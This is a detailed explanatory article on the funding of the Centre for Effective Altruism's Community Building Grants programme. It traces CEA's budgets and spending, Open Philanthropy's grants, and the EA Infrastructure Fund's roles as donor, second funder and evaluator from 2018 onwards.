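# Funding of the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants programme

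## The programme and its first budgets, 2018–2019

Effective altruism is a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. The term also refers to the community of people who try to act on those ideas by giving money, choosing careers and doing research on problems such as global poverty, animal welfare and risks to humanity's long-term future. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports that community. It runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, an online discussion site, and gives local groups advice and money.

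Volunteers run most local groups, which form around a university, a city or a country and put on talks, reading groups and one-to-one conversations about careers. Since 2018 CEA's Community Building Grants (CBG) have paid some organisers to do this work part-time or full-time. CEA's Groups team, which also supports the volunteer-run groups, has run the programme from the start. In March 2026, *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026) described the programme as funding professional city and national groups, with EA Funds, a set of donor-supported funds, taking over grant evaluation. Sums below are in US dollars unless marked otherwise.

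### Why CEA began to pay organisers

Few groups had paid staff in early 2018. In the comments under *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018), the organiser of EA Sweden could name only a handful, including Geneva, London and China. The Dutch group had gone back to part-time work because two full-time organisers could not raise enough to live on.

In its launch text, *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offered individuals and groups $5,000 to $100,000 for periods of three months to a year. CEA believed that a few large, established groups produced far more value than the average group. Earlier support had gone into starting new groups or had been spread in small sums over many groups. The new grants were meant to improve some of the most promising groups.

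CEA had considered similar plans before and dropped them for three reasons. First, the community was small, and a group needs enough regular attenders to work. Second, the best organisers had valuable alternatives, and CEA did not know enough about what groups achieved to tell them to give those up. Third, people rarely start a second group in a city that already has a stable one, so paying the current organiser might keep out a better one later.

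CEA wrote that by 2018 the community had grown, some groups had impressed it, and it had a clearer idea of what a good group does. Money had also become easier to find than talented people, and the grants might turn money into talent. These points address the worries about size and organisers' time fairly well, but they do much less to address the worry about entrenchment. CEA responded to that worry by telling grantees that the programme was an experiment.

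One reader of the announcement asked what a paid organiser could do that a volunteer could not. Those who replied said that organisers needed to earn their rent, and that even the largest groups reached only a fraction of the people they could, so more hours should produce more results. The only figure came from EA London, which estimated that its own first year with paid staff had achieved about half as much per pound as an established effective altruism organisation.

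### What one organiser cost

The default grant for full-time work was $45,000, made up of $35,000 for one organiser's living costs over a year and $10,000 for the group's general expenses. CEA was not the organiser's employer, so the grantee had to pay any income tax.

*CEA update, April 2018* (2018) reported over 30 applications for the first round, most of them for full-time work. In October the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported 22 offers totalling $623,000. Eighteen were for people working on their groups and four were for projects or general expenses. At $45,000 a year, $623,000 would fund a little under 14 years of full-time work.

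The offers CEA actually made came close to that. An anonymous critic, posting on the EA Forum in late 2019, added up the staff time from CEA's list of staff numbers and grant lengths, counting a part-time post as half. The total was 159 months of full-time work, or just over 13 years. The whole $623,000 therefore comes to about $47,000 per year of full-time work. Eight groups got full-time organisers and ten got part-time ones, several for only three or six months.

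CEA also imagined that "within a few years' time" the equivalent of 50 full-time people might be building local groups, with five more people supporting them. At the 2018 default grant, 50 organisers would cost $2.25 million a year, more than half of CEA's $4 million core budget for 2018. CEA published no budget for this, and the estimate excludes any rise in pay and the cost of the five supporting staff.

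### Plans and outcomes

In November 2018, CEA told donors in *CEA is fundraising for 2019* (2018) that it had a regranting budget (money for grants to others) of $3.7 million. This covered CBG and a sister programme, EA Grants, whose grants to individuals and start-up projects were usually less than $60,000.

A year later, Joan Gass, CEA's managing director, wrote in reply to the anonymous critic that CEA had spent $688,875 on CBG in 2018. CEA had no separate accounting line for EA Grants that year, but she thought spending on them was unlikely to have exceeded $1 million. On these figures, the two programmes spent less than $1.7 million in total, under half of the announced budget.

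Gass compared the $3.7 million with spending in 2018, but the fundraising post gives the figure alongside the core budget for 2019, and the gap with 2019 spending is wider. *CEA's 2019 annual review* reports $874,962 in CBG grants for 2019 and $199,862 in EA Grants for 2019 and early 2020 combined. Together, these amounts are about 29% of $3.7 million.

EA Grants probably explains most of the difference. CEA had earlier spoken of about £2 million for that programme in 2018 alone. But Ross (2019) explained in *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* that until December 2018 staff ran it alongside other jobs, with poor records and slow payments. At least one grantee waited about a year for the money. In the comments, the anonymous critic argued that CEA's announcements had led donors and applicants to overestimate the available funding. Ross agreed that the announcements had probably given a wrong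 impression, but she doubted that money was the main shortage and thought support and feedback for applicants were scarcer.

CEA granted "significantly more funding than we expected" in the first CBG round, because the applicants were better than it had hoped and it had become less worried about harmful side effects. After this round exceeded its expectations of early 2018, CEA expected growth that did not follow. Its later list of errors, *Mistakes we've made*, includes having been too optimistic about CBG in late 2018 and 2019, with "substantially less money being granted" than it had led people to expect.

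The two CBG figures for 2018 are also compatible, since $623,000 is the sum of the offers in one round and $688,875 is the programme's spending for the whole year. Gass did not itemise the difference, but CEA made at least one more grant that year, $14,000 in December towards the rent of a community space in Berkeley. The spending figure probably counts grants when CEA committed to them rather than when it paid them. Most first-round grants started in October and CEA paid quarterly by default, so organisers would have received a good part of the money in 2019.

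A second round, early in 2019, caused more confusion. CEA announced a cap of $150,000, which it contrasted with the $623,000 of the previous round. It then made ten grants worth $463,000, according to *CEA update, June 2019* (2019). The critic pointed out that more groups might have applied had they known. CEA replied that the cap had covered only new grants, not renewals (further funding for groups that already held a grant), and conceded that it had not made this explicit in the announcement.

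The staffing figures support CEA's account. Six of the ten grants were new, and they paid for 31 of the roughly 100 months of full-time work. If a month cost the same in new and renewed grants, the new ones totalled about $140,000, which was within the cap. But applicants could not have known from the announcement that three times as much money was available.

Renewals took 71% of the programme's grant money in 2019. *CEA's 2019 annual review appendix* lists $874,962 in grants that year: $625,067 in renewals for 10 groups or projects, $229,270 in new grants for 11, and $20,625 in exit grants for 5 whose funding CEA was ending. The programme as a whole had developed something similar to the entrenchment that had earlier been a worry in single cities. CEA concluded in the appendix that "[e]arly rounds were too large", because assessing renewals had taken staff time that should have gone into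 supporting grantees and planning. CEA was also late with some decisions and payments.

### The turn to outside donors

In October 2019, CEA wrote in *EA Community Building Grants: recent grants and changes to the application process* that most of the programme's money had so far come from CEA itself. From then on, the programme would try to raise most of its funds from external donors.

The money "from CEA itself" also came from donors. About two-thirds of CEA's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had given CEA £2,000,000 ($2,688,000) for general support, which CEA could spend on any of its work. In *CEA update, July 2018* (2018), CEA said that the grant would in particular support EA Grants and community building grants. The change in 2019 was therefore mainly a move from CEA's general funds to donations made specifically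 for CBG.

Open Philanthropy awarded CEA $1,755,921 in September 2019 in a grant titled *General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*. EA Funds' *July 2019* and *November 2019* payout reports list $120,000 and $100,000, respectively, for the Community Building Grants programme from the EA Meta Fund, which funds projects that support the effective altruism community.

CEA also raised the bar for new applicants when the programme's donors changed. It expected to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants between October and the end of the year, enough for one or two organisers at the default rate. This was partly because the last fundraising round for CBG had brought in slightly less than CEA expected, and a programme that depended on outside donors needed reserves so that it could always afford to renew existing grants. CEA was also looking for a new chief executive and did not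 want to limit that person's options. Staff wanted time to support grantees and develop policies on salaries and conflicts of interest. After its first assessments, CEA thought that grants varied greatly in impact, and it wanted to fund the best ones.

CEA also said it had raised the bar because applications had improved. In the same post, it acknowledged that better applications alone would be a reason to expand the programme. The higher bar makes sense mainly because reserves were low and staff were stretched.

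### What donors had to go on

In its November 2018 fundraising post, CEA promised a separate campaign for the two grant programmes once it had completed an impact review, in the first half of 2019. In May 2019 it added a note that the review would be late and that it would raise money for CBG during the year anyway. Staff had said on the Forum that the review would probably come in August, when most of the one-year grants would end. In July, Glass (2019) expected a deeper review by the end of the year (*Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants*). By November, CEA had no plan to publish an evaluation before the end of 2020. Staff had prioritised fundraising, grant decisions and strategy, and had found that the evaluation was more work than they expected.

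CEA also changed how it measured success. In 2018 it chose to judge a grant's first year by how many group members reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. It based its list of priority areas on one from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. A reader objected that this list favoured work on the long-term future, so a member who moved into global poverty work would not count. CEA answered that it would also count jobs with the poverty and animal welfare organisations on 80,000 Hours' job board. But in its review of 2019, CEA was "still in the process of determining" which outcomes to use. Instead of counting interviews, it described 25 people who had been significantly influenced by their groups, and warned that it had not investigated these cases thoroughly.

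*CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (Dalton, 2020), published in December 2020, gave firmer numbers from a survey of 145 members of groups funded by ten major grants from 2019. CEA judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It graded these cases by how much difference it thought the group had made, rating 64 as weak, 19 as moderate and 3 as strong.

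By CEA's own grading, three-quarters of the cases were weak. The grades are hard to check from outside. Dalton's example of a strong case is a technical researcher who attended more than 20 events in a year and, after a group retreat, went on to workshops and careers coaching. The weak example is a person who says they would not have considered their current job without the group, which sounds like a real effect. CEA was assessing its own grants and had no comparison group. The survey may also have missed cases, because fewer people answered than CEA had hoped.

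If the ten grants had used all of the $874,962 that CEA granted in 2019, each of the 22 moderate or strong cases would have cost just under $40,000. The true figure is lower because other groups shared that money. Whether the grants were good value depends on what the 22 people go on to do.

### Where the organisers were

The anonymous critic complained mainly about the programme's geographic distribution. CEA had published each group's staffing but not its grant, so the critic compared staff time, multiplying people by months and counting part-time posts as half. European groups had 89.5% of the staff time, North American groups 9.6% and Australian groups 0.8%. Geneva alone had 15.3%, more than all the groups outside Europe combined.

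The critic also put the programme's total at about $1.4 million, including an estimated $316,288 for the renewals of October 2019. CEA had not published an amount for these renewals, so the critic used the average of earlier rounds, about $3,960 per month of full-time work. The 89.5% figure is a share of staff time, so it does not depend on this estimate. The estimate was roughly right, since the critic's figures for 2019 total $779,000 and CEA later reported $874,962 for the full year.

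The size of this imbalance depends on the measure used. Europe had 43% of the groups in the directory the critic used and 53% of those in a survey Gass cited. According to a later comment, European groups drew 62% of the people who engaged with any group and 72% of new attenders. Even the last figure is 17 percentage points below Europe's share of funded staff time.

The critic blamed overlapping personal networks and limited publicity. CEA, whose groups staff worked in Oxford, had advertised the first round in one Forum post and one Facebook group. Gass replied that CEA had accepted 80% of applicants from the UK, 60% from the rest of Europe, 50% from the San Francisco Bay Area, 80% from the rest of the United States and 65–70% from elsewhere. These percentages are rough because there were few applicants, but they show no preference for Europeans when CEA chose among applicants. European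 applicants also tended to ask for more money, because many were national groups with several staff. Gass added that some of the strongest groups, including Oxford and London, happened to be in Europe.

The critic accepted that the imbalance came largely from who applied, and asked why so many applicants were European. Harri Besceli, who led the programme, answered that CEA did not understand this well. One of Gass's figures is consistent with the network explanation. By Gass's estimate, about half the applicants had spoken with Besceli beforehand, and CEA accepted 70% of those compared with 50% of the rest. Gass suggested that people who talked to Besceli first had a better sense of whether they were a fit. That may be so, but the acceptance rates would also differ in this way if knowing Besceli helped applicants. Gass also conceded that CEA should have built wider networks outside the Bay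 Area and the UK.

CEA's small grants for expenses such as retreats and food went to quite different places in the same year. CEA gave 80 groups a total of $93,000, of which 53% went to the United States and 21% to Europe. American organisers evidently knew how to apply to CEA for money, but far fewer of them had applied for a salary.

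## Open Philanthropy's grants and the budget since 2020

Open Philanthropy gave CEA far more money after CEA turned to outside donors in 2019 than before. But only two entries in its grants database mention Community Building Grants (CBG). Most of the other money was general support, and a few later grants went to the Groups team, which ran CBG alongside other work.

The table below lists the sums Open Philanthropy awarded, not what CEA spent in the same year. From 2023 the formal recipients were the Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF) in Britain and its American counterpart, EVF USA, because CEA was a project within these charities. EVF itself was previously called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The entries come from Open Philanthropy's database, Longterm Wiki, which copies Open Philanthropy's descriptions, and matching pages on the website of Good Ventures, such as *Centre for Effective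 Altruism* (2023). Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

| Stated purpose | Awarded | Amount | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General support and community-building grants | September 2019 | $1,755,921 | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| General support and community-building grants | January 2020 | $4,146,795 (two grants) | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
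| Groups team | October 2023 | £584,685 (about $710,042) | EVF | Good Ventures |
| Groups team | October 2023 | $276,127 | EVF USA | Good Ventures |
| Groups team | September 2024 | £240,000 (about $322,536) | EVF | Longterm Wiki |
| General support | March 2017 | $2,500,000 | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | June 2018 | £2,000,000 ($2,688,000) | CEA | Longterm Wiki |
| General support | February 2019 | $2,756,250 | CEA | Longterm Wiki |
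| General support | February 2021 | $7,500,000 (two grants) | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | March 2022 | $26,000,000 (two grants) | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | January 2023 | $4,700,000 | EVF USA | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | June 2023 | $11,000,000 | EVF | Good Ventures |
| General support | June 2023 | $2,360,192 | EVF USA | Good Ventures |
| General support | November 2023 | $3,342,240 | EVF | Good Ventures |
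| General support | November 2023 | $3,406,887 | EVF USA | Good Ventures |
| General support | May 2024 | $23,153,562 | EVF | Good Ventures |

CBG began in 2018, and general support from June of that year totals about $86.9 million. The entries that name CBG total $5.9 million, and those for the Groups team total $1.3 million.

Open Philanthropy sometimes changes a grant's amount after the award. In October 2024 it listed what is apparently the same May 2024 grant at $8,951,781, and by April 2025 it had raised the figure by $14.2 million to the amount in the table. It listed the November 2023 grant to EVF USA at $3,543,240 in April 2025 and reduced that figure by about $136,000 in August.

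In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CEA included none later than September 2024. The April 2025 increase may have taken the place of a new grant. But the list also omits five earlier grants for CEA that Open Philanthropy filed under Effective Ventures, so a 2025 grant could be missing for the same reason.

Two of those five grants, both made in May 2024, were for the cost of making CEA independent of Effective Ventures. EVF received $460,000 and EVF USA received $990,000. The list also has nine grants to CEA for other purposes, totalling $20.3 million. The largest were $8,875,000 for a coworking space in Harvard Square, $5,318,000 for a biosecurity coworking space and $5,000,000 for a discretionary fund. Another was $500,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund. None of the nine had paying group organisers as its stated purpose.

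In December 2022 Open Philanthropy also awarded $11,425,000 in general support to EVF, the umbrella charity that housed several organisations. This grant is easy to count by mistake because EVF is a federation "formerly known as the Centre for Effective Altruism", according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*.

### What the stated purposes mean for CBG

In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy gave CEA a single sum for "general support and community-building grants". This wording shows that Open Philanthropy expected some of the money to reach local organisers, but the wording sets no minimum. CEA made $874,962 in CBG grants in 2019, and the programme cost $1.32 million in 2020. Even if these awards had covered both amounts, about $3.7 million would have been left for CEA's other work.

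CEA decides how to spend general support, though Open Philanthropy may still have had local groups in mind when giving it. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2017), the write-up of the March 2017 grant, lists more support for local groups among the expected uses, along with new staff, higher salaries, conferences and EA Grants. No grant title after January 2020 mentions CBG, but Open Philanthropy may still have been paying for the programme through general support, which CEA could spend on it at any time.

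In its 2017 write-up, Open Philanthropy also estimated how much its grant would add to CEA's spending. If it renewed the $2.5 million grant the next year, it expected $3.1 million of the combined $5 million to raise CEA's budgets for 2017 and 2018. The remaining $1.9 million would partly make up for lower fundraising from other donors and partly go into reserves. Similarly, if a funder restricts a grant to the Groups team, CEA can move the general funds it would have spent there to conferences or the Forum, so the programme's total budget may hardly change.

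In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to keep its funding below half of CEA's budget. Its January 2020 awards equalled 69% of the $6.02 million that CEA had budgeted for that year. If the same percentage applied to CBG, Open Philanthropy's share of the programme's 2020 cost would be about $910,000. This is a rough guess at best, because it assumes that CEA spread each donor's money evenly across its budget, but some donors had given specifically to CBG.

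The grants for the Groups team are narrower, but they could pay for any of the team's work, including the salaries of CEA's own staff, so they don't show the CBG budget. The two made in October 2023 total $986,169. According to the *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (2022), the team gave organisers training, advice and written resources as well as funding, and it worked with university groups as well as city and national ones.

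CBG could also have cost more than $986,169, because CEA could add general funds. That sum is well below the $1.32 million that CBG alone cost in 2020. Either the programme had shrunk by 2023 or part of its money came from elsewhere, but the grants don't show which.

The September 2024 award was about a third of the two October 2023 grants combined. This may not reflect a steep cut, because Open Philanthropy's short descriptions do not give the period each grant was meant to cover. The May 2024 general support grant also grew within a year by many times the difference between these amounts.

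### How Open Philanthropy chose the amounts

A committee set the size of four awards in the table (February 2019, September 2019, January 2020 and February 2021), totalling $16.2 million. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the method. Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations and discussed, among other things, how much more money each could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget between the organisations, and could propose saving some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these proposals to set the awards.

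It chose an average over a majority vote or a consensus so that individual judgments would still count. If four members wanted to give an organisation $3 million and a fifth wanted to give nothing, the grant would be $2.4 million, an amount nobody had proposed. The award of $1,755,921 in September 2019 therefore reflects the members' averaged views on how much of a shared budget CEA should get, rather than an estimate of what CBG needed. There is no sign that the members voted on the programme separately.

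Open Philanthropy introduced the committee because its grantees in effective altruism had grown and it found it hard to judge how much to give each one. It also doubted that it understood their strengths and weaknesses well enough to hold them to account, given how much of their funding it provided. It added that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated.

That warning, last updated in September 2019, mattered for CBG in particular because CEA was about to ask outside donors to pay for most of the programme and had put off its own impact evaluation. Open Philanthropy did not claim to have examined CBG closely, so donors could not take the $1.8 million award of the same month as proof that it had.

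The committee ended in February 2022. Two Open Philanthropy teams replaced it, one for effective altruism work related to global health and wellbeing and one for "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could harm people worldwide, such as engineered pandemics or advanced AI, and capacity building means increasing the number of people and organisations that work on them. Every later grant in the table comes under the catastrophic-risk heading.

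Open Philanthropy has not always described its support for CEA in this way. According to Longterm Wiki, it filed the February 2019 grant under "Other Areas", as part of its work on growing the effective altruism community. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2019) describes the September 2019 grant as intended to grow "the EA community", while Open Philanthropy's own page describes the same grant as intended to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy probably revised its older descriptions when it reorganised its work, and Good Ventures kept the original text.

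The 2017 case for funding CEA had also been broader, resting largely on people who had joined the community and on pledges to give to charity. Open Philanthropy expected the pledges to lead to at least $150 million in donations that would not otherwise have happened. CEA had spent less than $5 million in its history. Open Philanthropy planned to check later on CEA's support for groups, among other things. It forecast a 75% chance that one of its analysts would think at the start of 2018 that CEA's support for student groups had improved, if she had enough evidence to judge.

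The catastrophic-risk heading explains why Open Philanthropy gave the money but does not limit how CEA could use it. CEA could use general support to pay an organiser whose group members mostly cared about global poverty. The heading probably matters more when a grant comes up for renewal, since a team with this remit has less reason to value a group whose members go into poverty or animal welfare work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still connects the movement with catastrophic risk. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement among those its fund supports, along with other networks that direct people and money towards reducing these risks.

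### What the programme spent

CEA's figure of $874,962 for 2019 covers grants alone. Dalton put the cost of CBG in 2020 at $1,320,000, the highest of any CEA programme. His figure combined grants with pay for one full-time member of staff and half of the Groups manager's time. The 51% difference between the two figures therefore overstates any growth in grants.

CEA's community health team provides a rough basis for subtracting staff costs from the budget. It made few if any grants and cost $300,000 for the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, or $120,000 each. At that rate, the 1.5 staff on CBG would have cost $180,000, leaving about $1.14 million for grants, 30% more than in 2019. CEA used the money to fund the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers in 20 groups and expected to add one to three more by the end of the year. That is about $57,000 per full-time organiser, compared with $47,000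 in the first round of 2018.

The 2020 figure may also be incomplete, because Dalton published his review in early December and it mostly covers January to October. The programme and overhead costs he lists add up to $4.27 million, but he expected CEA to finish the year about 15% below its budget of $6.02 million, or at $5.1 million. The listed costs are 83% of that total, almost exactly ten-twelfths. If they cover only ten months, CBG would have cost nearly $1.6 million over the whole year. The gap could equally come from EA Funds and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, since Dalton left both for a separate report.

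Money does not seem to have limited the programme in 2020. CEA underspent by $320,000 on its groups work because it hired fewer people and made fewer grants than planned. It also raised its bar for new CBG grants that year and expected to raise it again in 2021. The 20 full-time organisers were well short of the 50 that CEA had imagined in 2018.

Some of the growth was in places that earlier rounds had largely missed. Nine of the 20 groups were receiving a CBG grant for the first time, and the new grants went to groups in New York and Cambridge, England, and at Harvard, Brown, Yale and MIT. CEA had advertised specifically for organisers in New York and Cambridge. It hired none itself, but the search produced three full-time grantees, and Dalton thought that these grants would probably not have happened without the search.

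CEA reported separately that its help for other groups took $200,000 and two full-time staff. This help included $30,784 in small grants for the expenses of 38 groups. The year before, CEA had given 80 groups $93,000, and Dalton attributed the fall to the pandemic.

From 2021, neither Open Philanthropy's grants nor CEA's organisation-wide totals show how much the programme itself cost. CEA as a whole became much larger. In a review of 2025, its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, put that year's operating costs at $21.8 million, 7% more than in 2024, which implies about $20.4 million for 2024. Most of the increase came from taking over EA Funds and Trajan House, an Oxford office building. Without these two, costs in 2025 were $20.5 million, 0.4% more than in 2024.

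None of this is broken down by programme. The total excludes EA Funds' grants, but Zach and Oscar do not say whether it includes the grants CEA makes through CBG. For 2026 they set a goal of 10–15% growth in the number of participants in CEA's programmes, but no budget for CBG.

The legal charity's accounts for the year to June 2021 (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2021) also cover 80,000 Hours and the Forethought Foundation, which supports academic research, so a total for grants in those accounts would include more than CEA's own programmes. Because the financial year ends in June, it also covers half of each of two CBG years.

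## The EA Infrastructure Fund as donor, second funder and evaluator

The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) first gave money to Community Building Grants (CBG) in 2019, when it was called the EA Meta Fund. In 2021 the EAIF began paying organisers directly in places that CBG no longer covered. In March 2026 CEA announced that EA Funds, which runs the EAIF, would also evaluate CBG's grants.

### A donor to CBG, 2019

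In August 2019 the fund gave CBG $120,000 out of a $466,000 round, and in November it gave $100,000 out of $330,000. CBG was the second-largest recipient both times. Together the two grants equal about a quarter of the $874,962 that CBG granted in 2019, although the November money probably paid for work in 2020.

The fund had also given CEA $15,000 in November 2018, but not for CBG. According to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the fund managers expected CEA to use this money to expand its events, technology and community health teams.

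EA Funds explained in its payout report for the August grant that its managers had looked at several community projects over three rounds and found them hard to compare. A project's prospects depended largely on the people running it, and no single measure of success suited every project. It was also hard to credit any one organisation with a change in someone's career, and the managers suspected that this was why community projects were short of money. They concluded that one grantmaker should weigh local groups against each other and against other community work. CBG seemed the best candidate because it assessed applicants thoroughly and had a strong shortlist.

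The managers had little evidence of what the groups achieved. They mentioned an early assessment with positive results and planned to look more closely at individual grants if they kept supporting CBG. In November, EA Funds reported that the managers were still exploring ways to assess the extra groups their money would pay for. The managers approved of CBG's plan to make fewer new grants and spend more time on evaluation. CEA had put off its own evaluation, so the fund was relying mostly on its trust in CBG's staff.

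The fund already sent applications from local groups to CBG, but it paid for some one-off projects that groups ran. In August 2019 it received several applications that fitted neither category, such as coworking spaces and other longer-term projects. It decided to refer all of these to CBG as well and to keep considering one-off projects. One such project was a training course in operations work, for which the fund had given EA Norway a grant that March. (EA Norway later dropped the course after studying the problem further.)

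### The objection to a single funder

The referral rule left CEA as almost the only institution paying local organisers. On the EA Forum, one reader told the fund's managers that independently funding community building was one of their key responsibilities, and that having CEA as the only funder was unhealthy. Another feared that local groups struggled to raise money elsewhere because other donors assumed CEA had already funded the good opportunities. The anonymous critic of 2019 repeated this worry when asking CEA to publish the grants it had actually made.

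A third writer pointed out that private donors could give CEA's opinion too much weight if they treated its rejection of an organiser as a general verdict. A donor has some reason to be cautious when several funders have turned an organiser down, but in 2019 an organiser whom CEA had rejected might have had no other institution to ask.

A member of the fund's team replied that the fund still considered funding community projects that fell outside CBG's scope. It sent local groups to CBG because it could not give them the vetting and direct support they needed. Before each round, CBG also told the fund what extra money would achieve. This reasonably explains why the fund did not vet and support local groups itself, but it does not address the problem facing any organiser whom CEA wrongly refused.

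Harri Besceli, who led CBG, defended having one main grantmaker. He thought the programme, at about $1 million and 30 grants a year, was small enough for one specialist, and he worried that more independent funders would raise the risk of someone funding a harmful project. He estimated that he did 70% of the work on decisions, other CEA staff 25% and outsiders 5%. Two outside advisers reviewed his recommendations in the latest round. Their review gave some protection against one person's mistakes, but CEA still made the final decision.

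A few groups had other sources of money. Harvard's groups could draw on the university and wealthy alumni, and the Czech group had found private donors before CBG existed. A new group without such connections had fewer options.

### A second funder, 2021

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) closed Community Building Grants to new applications in August 2020, apart from a few urgent cases. In May 2021 CEA announced that the programme, which then funded 16 groups, would focus on 16 "key locations" and 17 universities. The EA Infrastructure Fund would, for the first time, consider paying organisers everywhere else.

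CEA used survey data and attendance at virtual events to choose the cities and countries with the most highly engaged members. These included London, New York, the San Francisco Bay Area, Germany and Australia. Nine of the 16 locations and four of the universities already had a CBG grant. Most of the groups CBG was funding therefore stayed within its scope, and the division mainly affected new applicants.

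At first, every organiser was to fill in the same form, which CEA's Groups team would send to CBG or the EAIF. By late June, groups outside CBG's scope could apply directly to EA Funds at any time. City and national groups outside the key locations kept their existing CBG grants until the grants ended, then had to apply to the EAIF for more funding. University groups that already had CBG grants continued to renew them through CEA.

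New applicants in the key locations had to wait for CEA to run a hiring round. CEA would not set dates until it had replaced Besceli, who was stepping down, though it might consider urgent cases earlier. An organiser in Warsaw could therefore apply to the EAIF immediately, while one in Boston, a key location without a grant, might have to wait.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the EAIF's managers, was to assess most applications from groups. The fund would usually ask CEA for its view but decide independently, using its own criteria. CEA expected those criteria to resemble CBG's, which covered an organiser's record and plans, the group's current members and the chance of attracting more committed ones. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) put the EAIF's balance at about $2.3 million and estimated that the fund could make $3 million to $6 million in valuable grants that year.

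CEA could have hired more staff and kept all the groups. It preferred a smaller programme because hiring rounds had taken a lot of time, even though they had produced strong organisers in New York and Cambridge. It also wanted to try giving organisers more intensive support, such as regular calls, before offering it widely. When a reader objected that leaving places out would reduce impact, a member of CEA's staff answered that the team had limited time for hiring, testing and expansion, and that learning what full-time organisers needed in a few places should let CEA expand faster later. The reader doubted this, saying that focusing on a few places usually improves quality but slows growth.

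Another reader thought CEA had chosen the wrong places. The reader argued that large groups had grown because they had capable founders, so they would do well with money alone, and that smaller communities in cities such as Seattle, Austin, Warsaw, Moscow and Copenhagen might need CEA's help more. CEA agreed that these cities could have as much potential as Stockholm or Prague. It had picked places that already had many members, and about half of those places had no paid organiser.

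This makes sense as a way to reach existing members quickly. But the objection was about where CEA's advice would make the most difference, and CEA could not answer it because it had no comparison of large and small groups. Its solution for the smaller places was EAIF funding, plus the small expense grants and basic advice that CEA offered everywhere.

The EAIF was less open than CEA about where it wanted to fund groups. CEA had published its list. In *What countries are worth funding*, a Romanian organiser whose applications the EAIF had rejected complained that the fund gave no direct feedback and that nobody could tell which countries it prioritised. The organiser accepted that the country might not have been the reason for the rejections.

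The EAIF became a second, fairly small source of money. Besceli (2025), in *Marginal funding at EAIF*, reported that the fund made $1.4 million in grants in 2024, of which $375,700, or 26%, went to effective altruism groups. He expected it to make $2.8 million in grants in 2025, with a similar breakdown by area. If the share was the same, groups would have received about $740,000. By then Besceli, who had run CBG until 2021, was one of the EAIF's two managers.

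### How independent the two funders were

CEA ran the Meta Fund's website and finances in 2019 and was formally the grantmaker. EA Norway, for example, needed CEA's approval to change its plans for a training course. CEA also appointed the fund's managers on the recommendation of the existing committee. EA Funds stated that CEA took no part in the managers' grant decisions, and there is no sign that CEA pressed them to support CBG. But the managers referred local groups to CBG, so their independence did not give those groups a second chance at funding.

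EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020, though both remained part of Effective Ventures. The 2021 division therefore gave some groups a decision-maker outside CEA, although the EAIF usually asked CEA about them. EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* describes the fund's managers as independent of Effective Ventures. It also says that the fund had given CEA general support and money restricted to CBG.

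Open Philanthropy, CEA's largest funder, also financed the EAIF. It gave $500,000 for the fund's grants in October 2021 and later added $4,929,000. Other awards covered both the EAIF and the Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds that mainly supported work on catastrophic risks. These included $7,783,000 over two years in February 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022), and $3,150,000 in May 2023, of which Good Ventures lists $150,000 for operating costs. Neither entry gives the EAIF's share.

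The two organisations also shared people. In August 2023 EA Funds reported that the EAIF's chair, Max Daniel, had also worked at Open Philanthropy since November 2022. His supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly advised the head of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh. Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of the funds' work and placed few restrictions on its money. But Parikh had talked with several fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he, or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for EA Funds, thought necessary.

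EA Funds and Open Philanthropy wanted more distance between them so that projects would depend less on one funder and people would feel freer to disagree with it. Daniel stepped down as chair, and Parikh began meeting a different board member. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund.

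EA Funds expected about $67,000 a month in other donations, which the match would raise to $200,000. Open Philanthropy would therefore still provide two-thirds of the EAIF's money at first, but the total would now depend on other donors' opinion of the fund. The expected $200,000 was also far less than the $800,000 a month that the EAIF thought it could spend well. Any local group applying in late 2023 was applying to a fund that was more independent than before but expected to be short of money.

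Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) lists another $5,026,513 that December for operating costs and grants by both funds. Some of this money may have been the match. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was paying only for operations. Good Ventures' *EA Funds* (2025) lists $602,000 for them in January, mostly for the salaries of staff who handle operations and grant logistics.

### The 2025 merger

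EA Funds had become more separate from Open Philanthropy but then rejoined CEA. Effective Ventures was closing down, and both projects needed a new legal home. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb, Zach and Oscar set 1 July 2025 as the target date for leaving Effective Ventures as one organisation. They thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA because it had only two full-time employees and made grants in several countries under complex rules.

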